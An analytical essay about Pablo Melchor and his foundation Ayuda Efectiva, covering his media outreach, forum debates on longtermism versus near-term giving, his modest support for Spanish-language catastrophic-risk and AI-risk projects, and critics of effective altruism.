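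Kapital's *K199. Pablo Melchor. Repensar la pobreza* (2026) was his second interview on that show and kept closer to his subject. The host started with questions from Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who won the Nobel prize in economics for experimental research on poverty. They ask why poor people miss free vaccination campaigns but pay for medicines they often don't need, and why children can attend school for years and learn nothing. The interview also covered why poor people have to live in the present, the weaknesses of social movements and life in a high-tax country. One part is titled "The world is terrible, the world has improved a lot, the world could be much better". That is a useful starting point for a fundraiser, because people who think nothing has improved may conclude that giving is pointless.

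Kapital lists Ayuda Efectiva among the supporters that make the show possible, and the episode notes include promotional text for the foundation, so Kapital is not an independent outlet in this case. It is unclear from the notes whether the foundation pays.

Other hosts raise money for the foundation. Tengo un Plan and El Estoico, a podcast on Stoic philosophy, both have donation teams on its website. El Estoico's host introduced Melchor as a friend in February 2026, told listeners that they were probably among the richest 5 per cent of people in the world, and presented the episode as a chance to practise the Stoic virtue of justice. In episodes like this, Melchor's message reaches people through ideas they already hold, but friendly hosts are unlikely to press him on the foundation's costs or its estimates of lives saved.

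### Do the mass media distort the message?

Many effective altruists are wary of the mass media because a short news item can give people a wrong idea that is hard to correct. They prefer what they call a high-fidelity approach, which spreads ideas through channels that leave room for detail and questions.

In 2020, Melchor defended his use of the press. He argued that effective giving is less likely to be misrepresented than effective altruism as a whole. He also thought that a new organisation is often better off with slightly inaccurate coverage than with none.

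Someone who wrote an article in favour of fidelity agreed with him on the EA Forum. This person wrote that some misunderstandings do more harm than others and that effective giving is close to ideas most people already have. They knew of no particular problems caused by earlier attempts to spread it. Another reader could think of only one counterexample, which came from a conversation rather than the media and had probably affected one person's donations.

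That is weak evidence, because someone who decides not to give because of a bad article is unlikely to say so on a forum for effective altruists. The Libre Mercado summary is a fairer test. It gets the main ideas across, including the importance of measuring results and the case for cash. But its headline advertises "anti-chiringuitos" humanitarian aid, using a slang term for organisations that exist mainly to consume public money. Together with the claim that most donations are wasted, this could easily deepen the distrust that Melchor is trying to overcome. It may also bring him donors who would never have listened to a conventional charity.

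The wider movement gets a more hostile reception. Melchor said in 2025 that a couple of Spanish journalists presented it as "some crazy cult", and that he had stopped reading them. In September 2026 a similar charge reached a much larger audience through the EFE explainer. In the version that ran in the Argentine newspaper La Capital, Sarah Yáñez-Richards introduced effective altruism as a doctrine that had conquered Silicon Valley's elites and that the Trump administration considered a sectarian "farce". So far the attacks support Melchor's distinction, because they concern the movement's role in AI and not mosquito nets. They also give him a practical reason to keep talking about giving under other names.

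### Does each country need its own books?

A forum user named Camille asked Melchor in 2025 whether France, Italy and Portugal should follow his example. Effective altruism may have struggled there because people are reluctant to take up ideas from the English-speaking world, in which case translations are not enough and each country needs its own books. Some people instead think the movement approached the wrong people, and they would rather pay for a group at an engineering or programming school than write a new book.

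Melchor thought both explanations might be partly true and that the choice depends on the goal. Anyone looking for the "nerds" with the greatest potential can expect that they already spend hours reading English online and will discover effective altruism much as they would in California. He saw more to gain from people outside that group, whom nobody else was reaching, and thought giving was an undervalued way to involve them.

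He is probably right about how people discover the movement, but those who find an idea online may not act on it. An engineering student who would have read about the movement anyway may still need other people around to change career, much as the Barcelona group needed an organiser to grow. A student group and a book about giving therefore serve different purposes, and it could be reasonable for a country to have both.

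Melchor suggested that the success or failure of his book would be useful evidence for other countries, but the result will be hard to generalise from because he had spent years getting to know podcast hosts before he published the book. When a reader asked for an English edition, he doubted that he could promote one properly in the English-speaking world.

### Karoteno

Lajara's Karoteno is for people whom Melchor's style may not reach. Lajara believes, partly from conversations with Melchor, that Ayuda Efectiva's focus on data appeals to analytical donors but may not move those who respond mainly to emotion. Karoteno would begin with an emotional connection and present the evidence afterwards. It would also turn giving into something like a game, with badges and public statistics.

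Lajara recognises that this could look frivolous. He plans to let donors switch the game features off, to award badges only for meaningful actions such as regular giving, and to send people who dislike the approach to Ayuda Efectiva. He puts the chance of matching Ayuda Efectiva's growth at 10 to 20 per cent. But he argues that Spain is a good place for a risky experiment, because a failure would do less damage there than in a country with more generous donors.

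Melchor started with global health alone, whereas Karoteno plans to open with global health, animal welfare and "Future of the Planet", which covers climate change and global catastrophic risks. If Karoteno attracts many donors to all three, Melchor may have been too cautious about what Spaniards would accept. If it fails, the reason will be harder to identify, because it would be trying a new tone, a game and a wider choice of causes at once.

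## What he has said and done about longtermism, existential risk and AI

Melchor has said very little in public about longtermism and almost nothing about AI. His own arguments consist of one exchange on the EA Forum, from his first years in the movement, and a few sentences from 2025 about what his book covers. His support for other people's projects is better documented. He advised the makers of a website on catastrophic risks, his foundation paid to keep it online, and he has a small part in a podcast. Neither his book nor the published topic lists of his recent long interviews include these subjects.

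### An eleventh reason to help people now

In 2018, members of the movement were arguing about how much its public materials had shifted towards AI and the distant future. That summer, the forum post *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* quoted a reader who had counted pages in the movement's handbook and found that AI took up 45.7 per cent of the sections on causes.

On 4 August, a user called RandomEA (2018) replied in *Comment on 'Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it'* with ten reasons for working on near-term causes. Some were reasons to think near-term work is more important, such as expecting the future to contain more bad than good, or distrusting calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Others applied even to people who ranked the far future higher, such as having skills better suited to near-term work.

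Melchor suggested an eleventh. He wrote that our children and grandchildren can also influence what happens in a hundred years, but only people living now can help the 700 million who are in extreme poverty today. He had seen no counter-arguments and asked whether this was a basic question of moral philosophy that he had missed.

A user named Carl answered that later generations cannot undo everything. If a war with weapons of mass destruction wipes out humanity this century, nobody will be left to take over the work. If unsafe AI with fixed and less valuable goals replaces our civilisation, people born later will have no say.

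Melchor fully agreed that anyone convinced of the need to act now against existential risks must do so. He then imagined a world like ours but without dangerous AI, pandemics or similar threats, where the future might still hold far more people than the present. He asked how we should weigh future people's interests against our responsibility to people alive today, whom nobody else can help.

Carl thought that even then our century would be unusual, because it could bring lasting changes short of extinction. He also pointed to the "astronomical waste" argument. The universe is expanding, so each year of delay in settling space puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, along with the lives people might have lived there.

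His other reply was an example about drowning children. Twenty are in a pond, and the people already helping will save ten of them, or twelve if you join in. One more child is lying on the bank and needs resuscitation, which only you know how to give. Eleven children survive if you stay on the bank, and twelve if you go into the pond. Carl concluded that you should go into the pond, although your help there is less unusual.

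The example defeats Melchor's argument as he first put it, because being the only person who can do something is no reason to do it if another action would save more people. The argument also depends on whom he meant by "we". Only the present generation can help today's poor, but that generation includes billions of people, and another donor could in principle replace any one of them. Donors to malaria charities make a difference because most other people do not give, and the same can be true of donors who pay for work on pandemics or AI.

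A narrower version of the argument still holds. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so postponing work on some long-term problems may do little harm, but a child who would die of malaria this year needs help now. Melchor's case is therefore more similar to Carl's than it first appears, since both depend on losses that nobody can reverse later. The choice between them then depends on how many lives are at stake and how much a given effort would change the outcome.

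Suppose one gift would certainly save a life, and another would reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten billion. The second gift would save an average of 0.8 lives among the roughly eight billion people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations will favour it by a huge margin. But while GiveWell can base its estimates for bed nets on trials, no trial can establish whether a donation reduces extinction risk by one in ten billion, by a thousand times more or not at all.

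Melchor's question about a world without existential risks was a good one because it separates two reasons for working on the future. One is that a disaster may be close, which gives even people who care only about the present generation a reason to act. The other is the large number of people who might live later. He accepted the first reason, provided the danger is real and urgent. He did not say whether he accepted the second, or how likely he thought a disaster was.

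In the same early period, he refused to call himself a "near-term EA" and preferred a portfolio of causes. He compared the portfolio to "worldview diversification", Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing its money among several moral outlooks. He wrote that he enjoyed having his views challenged by people who had reached other conclusions, and he wanted the forum to host discussions of each worldview in one place.

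In 2025, Melchor still described effective altruism as a question. In a footnote to his book announcement, he added that even "classical EA" was in its infancy and that nobody could say "solved it, let's move on". This reads as a mild objection to people who think the movement has outgrown global poverty as a topic, though he does not name any.

### The projects he supported

When Melchor introduced Ayuda Efectiva on the forum in 2020, he explained that one of the foundation's legal purposes, "protecting human life", also covers existential risks. This wording allows the foundation to work on existential risk but does not require it to.

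In 2021, Ayuda Efectiva helped launch riesgoscatastroficosglobales.com, a website that introduced global catastrophic risks to Spanish speakers. These are risks of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Jaime Sevilla, Melchor's former colleague at EA Spain, designed the site with Laura González, Juan García and Jaime Andrés Fernández. Melchor gave advice and feedback, and Ayuda Efectiva paid for its maintenance.

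The site offered a short introduction to the subject, profiles of Spanish-speaking experts and a contact form. Its makers planned to promote it among civil servants who managed risks for the Spanish government. The amount the foundation paid is not public, but it was probably no more than a few hundred euros a year, because the site was small and built with Squarespace, a website-building service.

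By March 2023 the site had grown into an organisation with staff. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2023) presented seven people, most of them Colombian or Mexican. The team's three priorities were to study how to feed people if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocked out sunlight, how to detect epidemics in Latin America, and how Spain should regulate AI. Spain was to be a testing ground for the European Union's AI rules, so the team hoped that good work there could influence the rest of Europe. It had money for three months and would spend it on food security first. The announcement mentions neither Melchor nor his foundation.

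The organisation, later called the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), did eventually work on AI. Guillem Bas, who joined as an intern, posted proposals for Spain's regulatory test scheme on the forum in April 2023, and a survey of concrete AI risks and a report on managing them in Spain that June. The post titles after July 2023 are about disease, laboratory safety and disaster planning in Latin America, and about funding. A forum index called *Effective altruism in Spanish* lists an appeal for funding in August 2023. Another followed in November 2024, and on 30 April 2025 the group issued an "emergency call" for support. It is unclear whether the ORCG still operates.

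Melchor made a small contribution early on, paying for a website before there was an organisation to support. Once the project needed to pay salaries, it needed a different kind of donor, and there is no sign that Ayuda Efectiva became one.

His next known involvement was in *La bisagra de la historia* ("The Hinge of History"), a podcast of interviews with Spanish-speaking experts on what its makers consider some of the century's most important problems. Melchor signed *Announcing La bisagra de la historia, a Spanish-speaking podcast* (2024) with the two hosts, Laura González Salmerón and Pablo Stafforini. The announcement describes his part as "occasional contributions". Amplify provided financial support.

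In the first episode, Adrià Garriga-Alonso discussed existential risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the second, the legal scholar José Jaime Villalobos talked about using law to protect future generations, including by regulating AI and synthetic biology. The makers promised an episode a month, but the third came out in February 2025, about nine months later. In it, Laura Sofía Castro spoke about measuring whether public policies work. She co-founded ACTRA, which tries to reduce violence in Latin America with cognitive behavioural therapy.

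Sevilla followed in March 2025. He explained that computing power, data and better algorithms drive progress in AI, and discussed whether shortages of energy, chips or data might slow it.

None of this shows what Melchor thinks. The podcast's Audible page credits only González Salmerón and Stafforini, and its descriptions of the episodes with Villalobos, Castro and Sevilla do not mention him. The announcement does not name Garriga-Alonso's interviewer. Melchor may have hosted an episode or asked some of the questions, but it would be wrong to attribute any statements about AI made on the podcast to him. His signature shows that he was willing to put his name to a project that opened with existential risk from AI while he was presenting himself to Spanish audiences as an advocate of fighting poverty.

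Spanish readers can find much more on these subjects at altruismoeficaz.net, which Stafforini announced on 11 March 2025. He directs Tlön, an organisation that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. The site launched with over 650,000 words, including the movement's handbook, dozens of other articles and hundreds of short encyclopaedia entries. Every page has an audio version. The audio feed, Altruismo Eficaz, covers existential risk and research on global priorities as well as effective altruism in general.

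One of the articles is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a well-known statement of the argument that Carl had used against Melchor. The Argentine voice actor Martin Wullich reads it aloud. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and Tlön thanked Melchor and eleven other people for feedback.

The site weakens one possible criticism of him. A Spanish speaker who becomes curious about existential risk after reading *Altruismo racional* can now find the main texts in Spanish for free. But they must first learn about the subject from somewhere other than Melchor's book.

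### Why the book leaves out AI

When he announced the book, Melchor himself asked why it did not discuss longtermism and "important causes from animal welfare to AI safety". That phrase is the nearest he has come to a public judgement on AI risk. It shows that he counts AI safety among the important causes, but not how important he thinks it is or what he thinks anyone should do about it.

He answered that he had written the book he wanted to write, about an idea he thought millions of people had yet to hear. He acknowledged that this idea no longer occupies people at "the expanding frontiers of EA".

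He has admitted that such a narrow focus could be a mistake, which matters more for AI than for most of the topics he left out. Readers can discover animal welfare through his foundation, which already has an option for it, but the foundation offers no similar route to AI safety. Although he hopes the book will be a "gateway", readers will reach AI only if they explore the wider movement by themselves. His choice is still easy to defend, because a book that tried to persuade sceptical Spaniards to donate and to worry about advanced AI might well have failed at both.

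In *AMA*, Melchor described the foundation's expansion beyond global health and named only animal welfare as an addition. The foundation does not seem to offer an option for catastrophic risks, so Spanish donors may first get one from Karoteno, if that platform opens with its planned causes.

The topic lists for his interviews with Tengo un Plan in December 2025 and Kapital in January 2026 include climate change and the weaknesses of social movements, but not AI or longtermism. These lists give only the main subjects, so he may have mentioned either topic in passing. His first Kapital interview had a broader title, "Altruismo eficaz", and he may have discussed the movement's other causes there.

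There is also no known public comment by Melchor on the two events that most damaged effective altruism's reputation. In November 2022, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. A year later, OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, briefly removed the company's chief executive.

### The critics he stopped reading

According to Melchor, the people in Spain who mention William MacAskill most often are the "hatchet-job-specialized journalists" who call effective altruism a cult. He did not name the journalists, but his account suggests that longtermism is their main target.

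Other critics have made a more serious case. AESE's *Três visões morais que fascinam Silicon Valley* (2023), an article in Portuguese, argued that some Oxford philosophers and some Silicon Valley multimillionaires share ideas that allow investments in AI, fertility start-ups and space travel to pass for moral priorities. It named effective altruism, a "hard" form of longtermism and a transhumanist campaign for higher birth rates.

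The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) goes further in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. She argues that longtermism presents artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and so encourages people to play down the harm that large AI companies do now, including to the environment. She cites Elon Musk, who has said that his businesses "are philanthropy." She also rejects the usual account of longtermism as a late offshoot of effective altruism and traces it to Silicon Valley instead.

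Crary has identified a real danger in the reasoning. Once someone counts trillions of possible future lives, almost any present harm looks small by comparison, and a company can use this to excuse what it does today. Carl's remark about lost galaxies shows how quickly such numbers can outweigh every other consideration.

But she conflates people who want to build such AI quickly with people who fear it. The Observatorio's reports on AI covered regulation and risk management, which don't require anyone to ignore present harms. The charge hardly applies to Melchor's own work either, since he asks donors to pay for mosquito nets. In 2018 he asked what we owe to people alive today when future people vastly outnumber them, which is close to Crary's concern. He could have answered critics of this kind with that question, and dismissing the worst of them as hacks leaves the better argument unanswered.

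### Should giving organisations raise money for the far future?

Members of the movement debated this in 2023, in the comments on Vasco Grilo's comparison of four giving organisations, including Ayuda Efectiva. Melchor does not appear in the discussion.

Grilo noted that 11 per cent of the pledge donations recorded by Giving What We Can, and 15 per cent of its other donations, went to "creating a better future". He thought this money did much more good than the rest. Jack, who had already criticised the multipliers, called that view highly debatable. He argued that longtermist projects are fewer, can absorb less money and take a very long time to show results. He doubted whether even Open Philanthropy, with more than $10 billion to spend, could slow AI companies down.

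Grilo replied that money could also increase the number of people working on AI safety, which he put at between 200 and 1,000. He thought donors could track progress through early signs, such as the ability to produce vaccines quickly or a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Jack called these weak substitutes for the randomised trials behind GiveWell's charities. A treaty counts as a donor's achievement only if it would not have happened without the donor's money, and he knew of no such treaty in the previous ten years.

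Grilo then questioned the evidence for global health itself. Trials can show that bed nets prevent deaths, but not the long-run effects of a larger population, including those on animals. He thought it unclear whether GiveWell's top charities do good or harm overall. This argument is also a problem for longtermists, because if unknown side effects make it impossible to judge a bed net, they make it at least as hard to judge a grant for AI research, whose intended effects are uncertain too.

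The two also disagreed about diversification, which bears on Melchor's portfolio approach. Jack saw Open Philanthropy's spread of grants as a sensible response to uncertainty. Grilo answered that a large funder has to spread its money because each extra million achieves less in the same field, whereas a small donor's gift barely changes a field's needs and should go wherever it does most good. He had once split his donations equally among four funds and now gave everything to the one for the long-term future. Grilo's reasoning is sound for a donor who trusts a single estimate of what does most good, but it is less useful to a foundation that advises thousands of people with different values, which is closer to Ayuda Efectiva's position.

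Jack said he would be surprised if any giving organisation raised most of its money for longtermist causes. His case is particularly strong in Spain, because many of Melchor's donors distrusted charities until they saw evidence of results, and a project to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened cannot offer the same kind of proof. This is a reason not to promote such projects first, but an organisation could still offer a separate fund, clearly labelled as more speculative, to donors who ask for one.
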